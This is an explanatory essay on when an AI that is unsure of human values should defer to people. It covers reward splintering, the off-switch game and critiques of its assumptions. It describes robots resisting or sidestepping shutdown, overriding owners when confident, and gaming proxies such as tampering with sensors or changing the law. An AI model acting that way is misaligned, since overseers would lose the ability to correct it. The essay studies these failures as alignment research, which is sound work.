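# Deferring to humans when an AI's readings of human values diverge, and what it costs

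## What it means for an AI's readings of human values to diverge

Value learning is the area of AI alignment research that studies systems that infer what people want from examples, ratings or behaviour, because nobody can write all of it down as a rule. Such a system learns from the cases its developers had available. When a new case is unlike any of these, several accounts of what people want may fit everything the system has learned but imply different actions, a condition called value ambiguity. One common proposal is for the system to defer to humans, which means letting a person's response inform or settle a choice that the system could make alone.

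Deferring to humans is appealing because the values in question are theirs. Theorists have studied the idea in the off-switch game, a formal model of when a machine does better by letting a person shut it down, and engineers build a modest version of it into software agents that ask which flight a customer meant. But people can tire of questions, have no settled view, be swayed by the wording of a question, reply too late or fail to understand the issue. Defining divergence precisely helps in weighing these problems, and much of the vocabulary for doing so comes from Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later at the company Aligned AI.

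### How a reward splinters

Armstrong observes that a word like "happiness" labels a set of features that usually occur together: smiling, feeling well, and saying so when asked. The label works as long as those features keep occurring together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain accompanied it. After medicine advanced, a person whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when features that used to occur together no longer do, and "reward splintering" when those features define the reward, the quantity the system exists to maximise.

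In his main illustration, developers train an AI to please the people it deals with. After each interaction, the person clicks a button to report being happy or disappointed, and the developers assign a reward of 1 for happy and 0 for disappointed. Later the AI develops a new feature that records whether the person smiled, and when it re-runs the old data, it finds that smiles predicted the reward almost perfectly. The reward could now have been about either clicks or smiles. This is harmless as long as whatever raises one also raises the other. But then some people smile and leave without clicking, while others, bored, click at random. Smiles and clicks no longer match, and nothing in the training data shows which of them the developers cared about.

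In another of Armstrong's cases, the AI is both a police officer and a social worker, and its aims are to make people happy and enforce the law. In some of its training encounters, somebody filled in a survey and no law was at issue. In others, a law needed enforcing and there was no survey. The AI earned its reward for succeeding at either aim. Because no encounter involved both, it hasn't learned how to weigh the two aims when enforcing the law will make somebody miserable. This is a harder problem than the smiles, where a developer can at least say "we meant the smile". The developer meant both of these aims, and saying so doesn't tell the AI which should give way when they conflict.

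A system's own power can also cause readings of a value that agreed during training to diverge. During training, the law is fixed. A system with enough influence over the law could satisfy "enforce the law" by changing it, and Armstrong would have the AI treat that kind of divergence with extra caution. Franklin and colleagues describe the same problem with carbon dioxide: an AI that aims to lower the concentration reported by a network of sensors may find it easier to alter the sensors than the atmosphere.

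More recently, *The Specification Trap* (2025) has argued that "consent" splits in this way into explicit approval and a choice free of manipulation. A system trained to obtain consent satisfies the first meaning but may compromise the second. The paper adds that retraining on new preference data will not fix this, because people express the new data in the old vocabulary. If that is right, it matters for anyone who plans to solve the problem by asking people, because a record that somebody "consented" does not show in which sense they did.

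Many splits need no attention. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly, but most changes leave one sensible way to extend the old concept. A car in a new colour, for example, is still a car. Further learning can also sometimes close a gap. The police AI might come to see happy citizens and enforced laws as two instances of a broader category, things its programmers approve of, and infer a reward that covers the conflict between them. The system therefore needs a way to tell when a split is large enough to matter.

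### A measure of divergence

Armstrong's proposal gives every candidate reward *r* a weight, *f(r)* = exp(−*d(r)* − *c(r)*). Here *d* is the distance between the candidate and the rewards that the developers actually assigned in the training data, and *c* is the candidate's complexity. A candidate loses weight by contradicting the examples or by needing a long description. Next, let *m(r)* be the most that the AI could expect to achieve, by the standard of *r*, if it pursued *r* and nothing else. The divergence is then

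Σ *f(r)* *m(r)* − *m*(Σ *f(r)* *r*).

The sum on the left uses the best action for each candidate separately, while the term on the right uses a single action, scored by the weighted mix of all the candidates. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when one action is best for every candidate.

Take two rewards, A and B, with a weight of one half each, and three options:

| Option | Payoff under A | Payoff under B | Average | Lower of the two |
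|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Either reward can reach 10 when pursued alone, so the left-hand sum is 10. The best available average is 6, so the divergence is 10 − 6 = 4. Now suppose there are only two options, with rewards of (10, 9) and (9, 10). The best option still differs between A and B, but the choice matters little because each option gives an average of 9.5. The divergence is therefore only 10 − 9.5 = 0.5.

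If the weights sum to one and represent probabilities, the divergence equals the expected gain from learning for certain, before acting, which reward is correct. A system that maximises the average can't expect to gain more than that from any question about A and B.

Doubling every payoff doubles the divergence, so a threshold ("ask whenever it exceeds 3") means something only after somebody has put the rewards on a common scale, which the formula does not do. The weights deserve even more suspicion. Suppose A and B are equally simple but B fits the training data worse by half a unit. B's weight is multiplied by about 0.61, which leaves A with roughly 62% of the total and B with 38%. Option 1 now averages 6.2 and option 3 still averages 6, so an AI that maximises the weighted mix will choose option 1, (10, 0), and leave B with nothing because A fits the data slightly better. But a better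 fit is poor evidence of what people wanted. Armstrong told AXRP that for an AI trained on videos of happy people, the degenerate goal of producing such videos fits the data perfectly, while the goal of making actual people happy fits a little less well. Similarly, the clicks in the survey example match the reward exactly, although Armstrong thinks smiles are a much more reliable sign of happiness.

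### What the system can do about it

The AI can act on its best guess by maximising the reward function it thinks is most likely. With payoffs of (10, 9) and (9, 10), this is sensible because a wrong guess loses only one point and the AI doesn't have to ask a human. With the options in the table, guessing is a gamble between 10 and 0.

The AI can take a conservative mix, choosing an action that is acceptable under every live extrapolation (every way of extending the old values that is still under consideration) instead of the best under one. Armstrong suggests maximising the sum of the logarithms of the rewards, or a smoothed version of their minimum. The logarithm of a reward falls without limit as the reward nears zero, so no gain for A can make up for giving B nothing, and the mix picks (6, 6) whether the weights are equal or 62 to 38. In the video example, it would produce many videos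 of happy people and also many happy people. The essay *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* describes a similar idea as a scale. At one end, a plan is only as good as its worst component, so any misgiving is enough to reject it. In the middle, the components are averaged. At the other end, one attractive feature is enough for the plan to be accepted.

Armstrong told AXRP that the conservative combination is "more a placeholder than a full method", and that it does not really work when the candidates are strictly antagonistic. A reward for human flourishing mixes easily with a reward for paperclips, because the world has room for both, but not with a reward for suffering. If the only options in the table scored (10, −10) and (−10, 10), there would be no compromise, and the cautious choice would be to do nothing.

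Stopping is therefore itself a response. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* makes "do nothing" the automatically acceptable default when every possibility is unpalatable, though its author grants in the comments that permanent paralysis would be a bad strategy for an AI, as it is for a person. The essay leaves open how sensitive the AI's conflict detector should be. The AI would never act if the detector were too sensitive, but would miss important conflicts if it weren't sensitive enough.

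The system can also defer to humans. Armstrong advises asking for the information that best separates rewards which carry high weight and are hard to maximise together. The survey AI would ask about the customer who smiled and left without clicking, since asking about someone who smiled and clicked would teach it nothing. He expects the method to fail eventually, once a system can foresee which answer each question will get. Deferring also combines well with the other responses, since a system can settle for (6, 6) while it waits for a reply.

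### Three forms of deferring

"Ask a human" can mean at least three arrangements, which require quite different things of the human. Suppose the police AI comes across an unlicensed street trader whom the whole neighbourhood likes.

The AI could send a clarification query, asking how much a minor licensing breach matters against the goodwill of the street. The person needs a view on that and the ability to put it into words, but they need not know what the AI might do next, because the AI still makes the choice. In an approval request, the AI proposes to close the stall and goes ahead only if the person says yes. General views about licensing then matter less than the ability to see that this proposal is bad, which takes some understanding of its consequences and enough attention to refuse. The person does not have to think of anything better. In a handover, the AI passes on the whole case,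 and the person needs the time and skill to find the options, foresee the results, weigh them and choose.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) draws a similar distinction, grading software agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A clarification query makes the user a consultant, who supplies expertise, preferences and general direction while the agent plans and acts, and who may be unable to take direct control. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the same levels, describes the approver as hearing from the agent only when a specified risk needs approval. Handover has no exact counterpart, but is closest to the role of the operator, who does most of the planning and deciding, or of a collaborator who takes over work the agent has begun.

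Evidence about one form may not apply to the others. If an experiment finds that people approve bad proposals, it has measured their attention to approval requests, and the same people might answer an open question about their priorities very well. Someone with firm and consistent values may still fail to spot the one dangerous line in a long plan.

### Values, requests and facts

Most research on when an AI should ask is not about values. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agents built from large language models, distinguishes ambiguity in a request, which calls for clarification, from ignorance of a fact, which calls for looking it up or deferring. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction for robots, attributing uncertainty mainly to the agent's lack of information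 and ambiguity to the user's instructions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, show how an agent goes wrong when it confuses what it should ask the user with what it should look up. An airline customer wants a later flight. One agent asks the customer for a ticket number that it could have found in the booking system. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong one. Only the customer can supply an unstated preference. But when Li and colleagues sorted 19,022 events from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers, they found that 89.1% concerned information about the world and 10.9% concerned information held by the user, so an agent that asked the user whenever it was in doubt would usually have asked the wrong source.

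Value ambiguity is different from missing facts or unclear instructions. The police AI could know every fact about the street trader and have perfectly clear instructions, and still have no way of ranking the law against the neighbourhood's happiness. A customer who makes an ambiguous request normally knows what they meant and is the right person to ask. When values are ambiguous, there may be no answer yet that anyone could give, and the people affected may not be the people giving the instructions.

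The usual measures also differ in whether they account for the stakes. Li and colleagues detect user-side ambiguity by sampling several interpretations of the customer's goal and computing how far the predicted next actions differ between them. This score depends only on how much the actions differ. If each reading points firmly to a different option, both worked examples above score one bit, the maximum for two readings. Armstrong's measure gives 4 for one and 0.5 for the other. An agent that relied on disagreement alone would interrupt somebody as readily over half a point as over four.

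### No question without noticing

All of this depends on the system detecting the ambiguity. Under Armstrong's formula, a system with only one candidate reward has a divergence of zero in every situation, however badly that candidate fails. Franklin and colleagues mention agents trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When testers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. An agent that has learned only to go right has no second goal to compare with the first, so it has no reason to ask which one was intended.

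Current language-model agents are not much better at noticing gaps in a request. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) took questions from three research benchmarks, removed details such as the period or the technical terms, and gave them to three agents that search the literature and write reports. They sorted the responses into Ask, Assume and Unaware, where Unaware meant that the agent showed no sign of recognising a gap. Unaware was the most frequent category for all three agents. When agents did recognise a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, and in three of the four conditions their answers lost more quality than the Unaware ones, perhaps because the gaps that agents recognise are the serious ones. The citations remained sound throughout, even though the answers addressed a question the user had not asked.

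A model may also notice that a question is ambiguous and still not ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models classified the ambiguous ones correctly, often 60 to 80% of the time. When asked to respond to the questions instead, the models typically gave an answer in more than 95% of cases, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The classification scores overstate how well the models recognised ambiguity, though, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous.

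In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report, at each step, their confidence in the next action separately from their doubt about whether the request was complete. An agent shopping for a shirt may have low confidence because there are hundreds of similar shirts, in which case it should proceed with care, or because nobody mentioned a size, in which case it should ask. A single confidence score can't distinguish these cases. On a set of household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete, separate scores raised F1, a measure that penalises both missed and needless questions, by 73% over a single score, averaged across five models. However, an agent can find a missing shirt size by checking the request against the product page. It has no comparable way to find the first case where "enforce the law" and "make people happy" conflict,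 and will notice the conflict only if it already has both readings in mind.

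## The argument for deferring and its premises

An AI that has noticed a conflict between its readings of human values still needs a reason to ask about it. Developers can program it to ask, but a system that expects to do better alone has a motive to get around that rule. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a machine would itself prefer to let a person decide whether to turn it off, the most drastic correction. They quote their co-author Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to explain that a machine with a fixed objective has grounds to prevent shutdown, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

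The argument for deferring is that a machine trying to benefit a person, but unsure what would benefit her, gains something from letting her veto its actions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the off-switch game fits any situation in which an agent can pass a decision to a human, so the argument applies to deferring in general.

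### How the game works

The players are a human and a robot, which stands for any AI system. The robot is considering one action, which has some value *U* for the human, positive or negative. She knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once and give her no chance to intervene, it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or it can switch itself off. Both players receive the same payoff:

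| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would refuse | Payoff if the human would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Propose and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

This is the simplest form of approval request. In the case of the police AI and the popular street trader, the action might be closing the stall. *U* is positive if licensing law matters more here than local goodwill, and negative if it matters less.

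Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*. The first term is the expected value of waiting. The second is the best the robot can do without her, which is to act if the expected value is positive and stop if it isn't.

Their first theorem assumes that she allows the action exactly when *U* is zero or more. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Acting at once is worth *G* − *L*, where *G* is the probability that the action is good times its average gain when good, and *L* is the probability that it is bad times its average loss when bad. Stopping is worth 0. Waiting is worth *G*, because she refuses the action exactly when it is bad. Waiting therefore beats acting by *L* and beats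 stopping by *G*, so Δ is the smaller of the two. The argument holds even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, though the gain from waiting shrinks as *L* does.

For this choice, the smaller of *G* and *L* is also Armstrong's measure of divergence. A perfect approver is therefore as valuable as any answer could be, because the right choice depends only on whether *U* is above or below zero.

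For waiting to help, her choice has to depend on *U*. If she allowed actions at random with probability *p*, waiting would be worth *p*(*G* − *L*), which is never more than the better of acting and stopping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare random shutdown to lightning, which can also turn a robot off but gives no information about whether the robot's plan was bad.

### What the proof assumes

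The proof assumes that the robot is uncertain about *U* and aims at the human's good, and that the human approves all good actions and no others. It also assumes that asking the human loses no utility and that stopping has a utility of zero.

The argument assumes that the AI aims at the human's good, a premise that is easy to miss because it is built into the payoff table. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that getting an AI to optimise a human's utility at all is "a difficult open problem". An AI that values only videos of happy people, like the one in Armstrong's example, does not have the payoffs the game assumes. The developer's refusal shows that she dislikes the plan, but her dislike does not reduce the number of videos, so to the AI the refusal is only an obstacle. The theorem applies to an AI that has the right goal and is unsure of the details, but not to one that has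 the wrong goal, however uncertain it is about other things.

The robot may also become sure of *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that it will then defer only to a human who never errs, because human oversight can no longer improve the outcome and human mistakes can make it worse. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines this and other weak points of the result. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of games, including the off-switch game, in which a human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows. A comment under the essay describes an AI that has finished learning and is convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When she begs for chocolate, it concludes that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes and serves vanilla. This would be tolerable if the AI were right, but if it is wrong, nothing she says can now correct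 it.

Setting the value of stopping to zero is partly a choice of scale, since *U* can measure the difference between acting and not acting. The more substantive assumption is that if the human refuses an action, the outcome is the same as if the robot had stopped at once, which is false when waiting does damage. The argument also assumes that asking the human has no downside. This is an obvious simplification, and how often it makes sense to ask depends on how large the downside is.

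The game also lasts only one round. Freedman and Gleave extend it to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to switch off. In the original game it would comply, because it had no better option. With 99 rounds left, the other action might still prove valuable, so the robot stays on, does nothing for now and proposes that action next. Adding a third reply, "wait", restores the argument for deferring. The human can then reject a proposal without switching the robot off, so an instruction to switch off implies that no action is worth taking.

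Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their model is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. With other sources, a robot might disable the switch, study those sources and then decide for itself. Value learners usually have other sources, such as the examples developers trained them on, so the game shows why human information is valuable but not why the robot must get it from a live person who can refuse.

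### How good the advice has to be

The assumption of a faultless human matters most in practice. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells and extends an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

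Now suppose Rob is more confident, and his estimate runs from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Alice approves with probability 90%, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. She is as well informed as before, but her answer adds only half a point because booking at once is unlikely to be a mistake, and any mistake would be small.

Alice's answer might be wrong with probability *e*, regardless of what the hotel is worth to her, perhaps because she misreads the message or Rob mishears "no" as "yes". Good bookings then go ahead with probability 1 − *e* and bad ones with probability *e*, so asking is worth (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*. For the doubtful Rob, *G* is 18 and *L* is 0.4 × 20 = 8. For the confident Rob, *G* is 40.5 and *L* is 0.5.

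| Rob's estimate | Book at once | Ask, if Alice never errs | Ask, if she errs with probability *e* | Asking pays up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 18 − 26*e* | *e* ≈ 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 − 41*e* | *e* ≈ 1.2% |

When Rob is doubtful, he should ask even an adviser who is wrong three times in ten, but when he is confident, he should ignore one who is wrong only once in fifty. The difference comes from how much a correct refusal saves and how much a mistaken one loses. When Rob is confident, a correct refusal saves 5 points on average, while a mistaken one loses 45. At an error rate of 1.2%, nine out of ten of Alice's refusals are still correct, but the tenth loses as many points as the other nine save. When Rob is doubtful, bad bookings are more common and worse, with a correct refusal saving 20 points and a mistaken one losing 30.

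When the system's best guess is to act, asking is worthwhile as long as the adviser's error rate *e* is below *L*/(*G* + *L*), the possible loss as a share of the total stakes. This share approaches one half as the possible gains and losses come into balance, so in ambiguous cases even an adviser slightly better than a coin toss can be worth asking. A system that is undecided between two readings of a value can therefore learn from a hurried or half-informed person, while one that is nearly sure of its reading needs an expert, by its own estimate.

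Alice may fail to stop bad actions at a different rate than she blocks good ones. Wängberg and colleagues show that for any pattern of beliefs and errors, the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Asking beats acting when the human's catch rate (the share of bad proposals they reject), divided by the share of good proposals they reject, is greater than *G*/*L*. For asking to be the better choice, Alice has to be more than 2.25 times as likely to reject a bad hotel as a good one if Rob is doubtful, and more than 81 times as likely if he is confident.

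A person who approves everything catches no bad proposals and refuses no good ones, so asking them is worth exactly as much to the robot as acting at once. The robot has no reason to stop asking, even though the approvals no longer protect anybody. In the off-switch game, mistaken refusals sharply reduce the robot's incentive to ask, while mistaken approvals barely affect it. A robot's willingness to ask is therefore weak evidence that anyone is checking its proposals properly.

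### People who err more when less is at stake

A fixed error rate is a harsh model, because it makes Alice as likely to refuse a hotel she would adore as one she barely likes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" human who allows the action with probability

π(*U*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)).

β measures how error-prone Alice is. At *U* = 0 she is equally likely to say yes or no. At *U* = β she says yes 73% of the time, and at *U* = 5β more than 99% of the time, so her mistakes are concentrated where they matter least. If Alice is noisily rational in this way, the confident Rob gains from asking her until she is wrong nearly 8% of the time, compared with 1.2% if her mistakes are equally likely at every *U*. An overall error rate is therefore little help in judging whether someone is worth asking without some knowledge of which questions they get wrong.

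If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is the rate at which the probability of approval rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it for no reason, as the lightning would. The other term is what it gains because she overrules it for a reason, and it grows with both the robot's uncertainty and how strongly her decision depends on *U*. When μ is zero, the robot has no best guess for her to overrule, so waiting is best however noisy her decisions are.

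At the other extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely, and the toddler would struggle to recognise a fault in the driving, let alone respond sensibly to it. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, and in the model the car prefers to carry on without consulting the passenger. Few people would disagree, but the calculation is the same as the confident Rob's, and a car that mistook an adult passenger for a toddler would ignore her for the same reason.

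A designer might try to avoid this problem by making every robot so uncertain that it always prefers to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a version of the game in which the robot receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. Raising the robot's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait, but the robot produced the most value for the customer when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and less as the designer raised its uncertainty beyond that point. This value fell faster when the robot had more actions to choose from. Wängberg and colleagues summarise the result as a robot that defers readily but is too inefficient to be useful.

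A veto can only remove options. Suppose a police AI could close an unlicensed trader's stall, fine him, issue a warning or help him apply for a licence. If it disregards everything it has learned about the street, it has no basis for choosing which to propose. An officer who rejects each bad proposal prevents harm, but the trader still has no licence. Approval requests work well only if the system has learned enough to make a sensible proposal and is uncertain enough to accept a refusal.

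### Learning an answer and obeying it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a theorem about free information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. The idea is older: Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces forerunners to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The theorem concerns an agent that maximises expected utility and can observe something at no cost before choosing. If *E* stands for each possible observation and *f* for each available act, then

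Σ *p*(*E*) max<sub>*f*</sub> E[*f* | *E*] ≥ max<sub>*f*</sub> E[*f*].

The left side is the agent's expected value if it observes first and then picks the best act given what it saw, and the right side is its expected value if it picks now. The left side cannot be smaller, because the agent can always ignore what it saw and take the act that looks best now. So it never expects to lose by observing first, and it expects to gain if some observation would change its choice.

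Neth distinguishes deferring to Alice from merely hearing her answer. When Rob defers, Alice's answer is final, so he can't hear "no" and book anyway. If she never errs, this makes no difference, because Rob would never want to overrule her. If she errs 2% of the time, the confident Rob values deferring at about 39.7 and acting at once at 40. Merely hearing her answer is also worth 40, since he would book whatever she said. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends Good's result to agents that learn from uncertain evidence, which fits the view that obeying unreliable answers can be harmful even though learning from them is not.

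Good's theorem supports a clarification query, in which the system keeps the decision, under quite weak conditions, but it supports an approval request, in which the person's answer is binding, only if the person is reliable enough. Most people who want an AI to ask first presumably want their answer to be binding. They would not be satisfied with an AI that asks for Alice's view and then makes the booking regardless, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

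Neth's other objection is that the value of free information depends on how an agent makes decisions, and some reasonable agents do not always want it. One kind follows philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose such an agent starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each improvement on it multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. A booking is worth 10 if Alice likes it and −10 if she doesn't, and the agent is 70% confident that she will. It values booking at −10 + 0.49 × 20 = −0.2, so it prefers to do nothing.

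Suppose the agent is now offered a free but weak hint, which will move its confidence to either 72% or 68% with equal probability. At 72% it would book, because booking would then be worth about 0.4. But before the agent sees the hint, the plan of taking it and booking if it is favourable has a 36% chance of 10, a 50% chance of 0 and a 14% chance of −10. The agent's rule values this plan at −1.3, which is worse than doing nothing, so it declines the hint. It foresees that weak evidence could lead it to take a risk that it dislikes now. It would still want a fully reliable answer from Alice, which it values at 4.9. The objection is therefore most serious for doubtful evidence, which is what a person with a vague or wavering opinion provides.

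Good's theorem also fails for some agents that use ranges of probability instead of single numbers, as *Can free evidence be bad?* shows for several plausible decision theories. Developers might want such an agent because nobody has good grounds for exact probabilities about human values. A system that uses a conservative mix, scoring each action by its worst result across several readings of a value, also does not maximise an expectation, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will choose to receive an answer.

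The argument for deferring requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is also certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, by a rule called conditionalisation. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that an agent unsure of this can have good reason to refuse free and relevant information. A sophisticated AI would probably have some such doubt, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth's argument establishes that there is some decision in which refusing is right, which is enough to defeat a proof that an AI will always defer. It does not establish how often a real AI would fail to defer.

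Misleading answers seem the more practical worry. People lie about what they want, deceive themselves and say things for strategic reasons. Neth notes that the 1.2% threshold is not special, because for any error rate above zero there is some level of confidence at which Rob stops asking. Making Rob ignore the possibility of misleading answers would restore the guarantee, but Rob would then understand people poorly, and most useful work requires understanding them.

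### When the system misjudges people

Neth accepts that Rob's refusal to ask can be rational, and even acceptable to an onlooker, if Rob's starting beliefs are sensible. But an AI that won't obey somebody who is probably wrong has to judge for itself who is probably wrong, and its starting beliefs may be mistaken. Suppose the truth about hotels like this is the wide range from −40 to 60, but Rob believes the confident range from −10 to 90, and Alice errs 5% of the time. Rob calculates that asking is worth about 38.5 and booking 40, so it books. In fact asking would have been worth 16.7 and booking 10, so Rob loses 6.7 points even though it follows the argument correctly.

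This undermines one attraction of the off-switch game, which was that developers wouldn't have to write down human values exactly because the machine would defer wherever they had left something out. If deferring depends on the machine's starting beliefs about human values, developers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably no easier. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. The AI is fairly sure that people would accept this and slightly doubtful that it would understand their answer, so it goes ahead.

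In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a human who gives a series of orders and a robot that uses all the orders so far to estimate her preferences before deciding whether to follow the latest one. They prove that constant obedience is the best policy only if she never errs. If she sometimes gives a poor order, a robot that infers her preferences correctly will do better than one that always obeys. As the robot learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones available. It eventually gains more from this independence when her judgement is worse, although it also learns more slowly from poor orders. For example, a self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

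The case for obedience rests on what happens when the robot's model of a person's values is wrong. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the value of each action depended on ten features, and varied how many the robot's model contained. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot that was missing features obeyed too little, and could do worse than if it had followed every order. An order that serves a missing feature looks like a mistake to the robot. If the police AI's model leaves out a neighbourhood's goodwill, an officer who tells it to leave the stall alone seems careless about the law.

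Obedience here protects against the kind of failure seen in the CoinRun agents. The off-switch argument does not cover that failure, because a system with only one reading of its goal has no uncertainty about it. Milli and colleagues propose a warning sign that does not require the system to represent the missing feature. It relies on a robot that always acts on whichever preferences make the human's orders most probable. Given a single order, such a robot will choose the ordered action unless no preferences in its model could make that action the best choice. Frequent disagreement with single orders therefore suggests that the model lacks something. In their test, the robot obeyed ten orders while checking how often it would have chosen the ordered action if given each order alone, and it kept obeying unless that rate was close to 100%. This robot did better than one without the check when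 features were missing, and equally well when none were. The method also does not need an accurate estimate of how error-prone the human is, since a wrong estimate does not change what the robot does.

The simulations, however, drew every feature at random and independently, so a missing feature affected the orders from the start. With reward splintering, the effect can be delayed. As long as smiles and clicks go together, a robot that knows only about clicks will agree with every order and pass the test. Its error will appear only when they separate, after it has stopped obeying by default. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Splintering is a reason for robots to err on the side of obedience even later, in any situation that differs markedly from those in which they earned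 their independence.

Other researchers would rather not make obedience depend on the system's estimates at all. MIRI's *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Carey's reply to the off-switch game, argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. Such systems might need only one small, verified module to work correctly, rather than a whole set of prior beliefs about human values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) divides an agent's goals into five, including deference, keeping the off switch accessible and doing its task, and ranks them so strictly that success at the task can't outweigh deference. It proves that such an agent accepts correction in a single round of a game where human and machine may see different things. It also bounds the probability of failure over many rounds when the agent has learned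 its goals only approximately. Under this ranking, Rob's confidence would no longer justify not asking. The car would also have no justification for ignoring the toddler, unless somebody has specified in advance whose refusals count.

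## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

The off-switch game leaves out the time a person spends answering and the delay to the work. In practice, a system has to account for both, so it needs a rule for when to ask. The usual rule, from 1960s decision theory, is to ask only if the expected gain from the answer outweighs the time and delay. This gain, called the value of information, is how much the expected outcome improves because the answer arrives before the action. It is the difference between the two sides of Good's inequality, which is never negative but may be too small to justify asking.

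### Informative questions that change nothing

Many systems instead ask whichever question most reduces their uncertainty. Suppose a household robot is making breakfast. It has no idea which of four mugs its owner likes best, but three of them are in the dishwasher. It is also 90% sure that she drinks dairy milk. Dairy milk scores 10 if she drinks it and 0 if she doesn't, while oat milk scores 6 if she drinks dairy and 10 if she doesn't.

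If the robot doesn't ask, it pours dairy milk and expects to score 9. If it asks about milk, it pours the right one and scores 10, so the question is worth 1 point, and the robot should ask when interrupting her lowers the score by less than that. The question about mugs is worth nothing, because the robot will use the clean mug whatever she replies. Yet the mug question would yield more information: 2 bits, because her answer would settle a choice between four equally likely possibilities, compared with only 0.47 bits for the milk question.

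Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove that an answer has value only if it might lead the agent to switch plans. Some answers would raise the agent's estimate of its current plan and others would lower it, but these changes average out to zero. They also show that asking for information's sake is a special case of the same rule for valuing questions, in which the agent's goal is to assign a high probability to the truth instead of to make a good breakfast. Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents in general, between a high chance of failure and the key issue of whether stepping in now would change the outcome.

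### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built the rule into a method called REVOIR, which runs on an ordinary language model without further training. One of their test questions is "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?", which is ambiguous because the film has several versions.

REVOIR first estimates what the user meant. The language model lists up to five readings of the question, such as one about the 1947 film and one about the 1994 remake, and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. REVOIR turns these scores into weights that sum to one. To estimate the value of answering now, it drafts an answer, scores the draft against each reading and takes the weighted average of the draft's scores.

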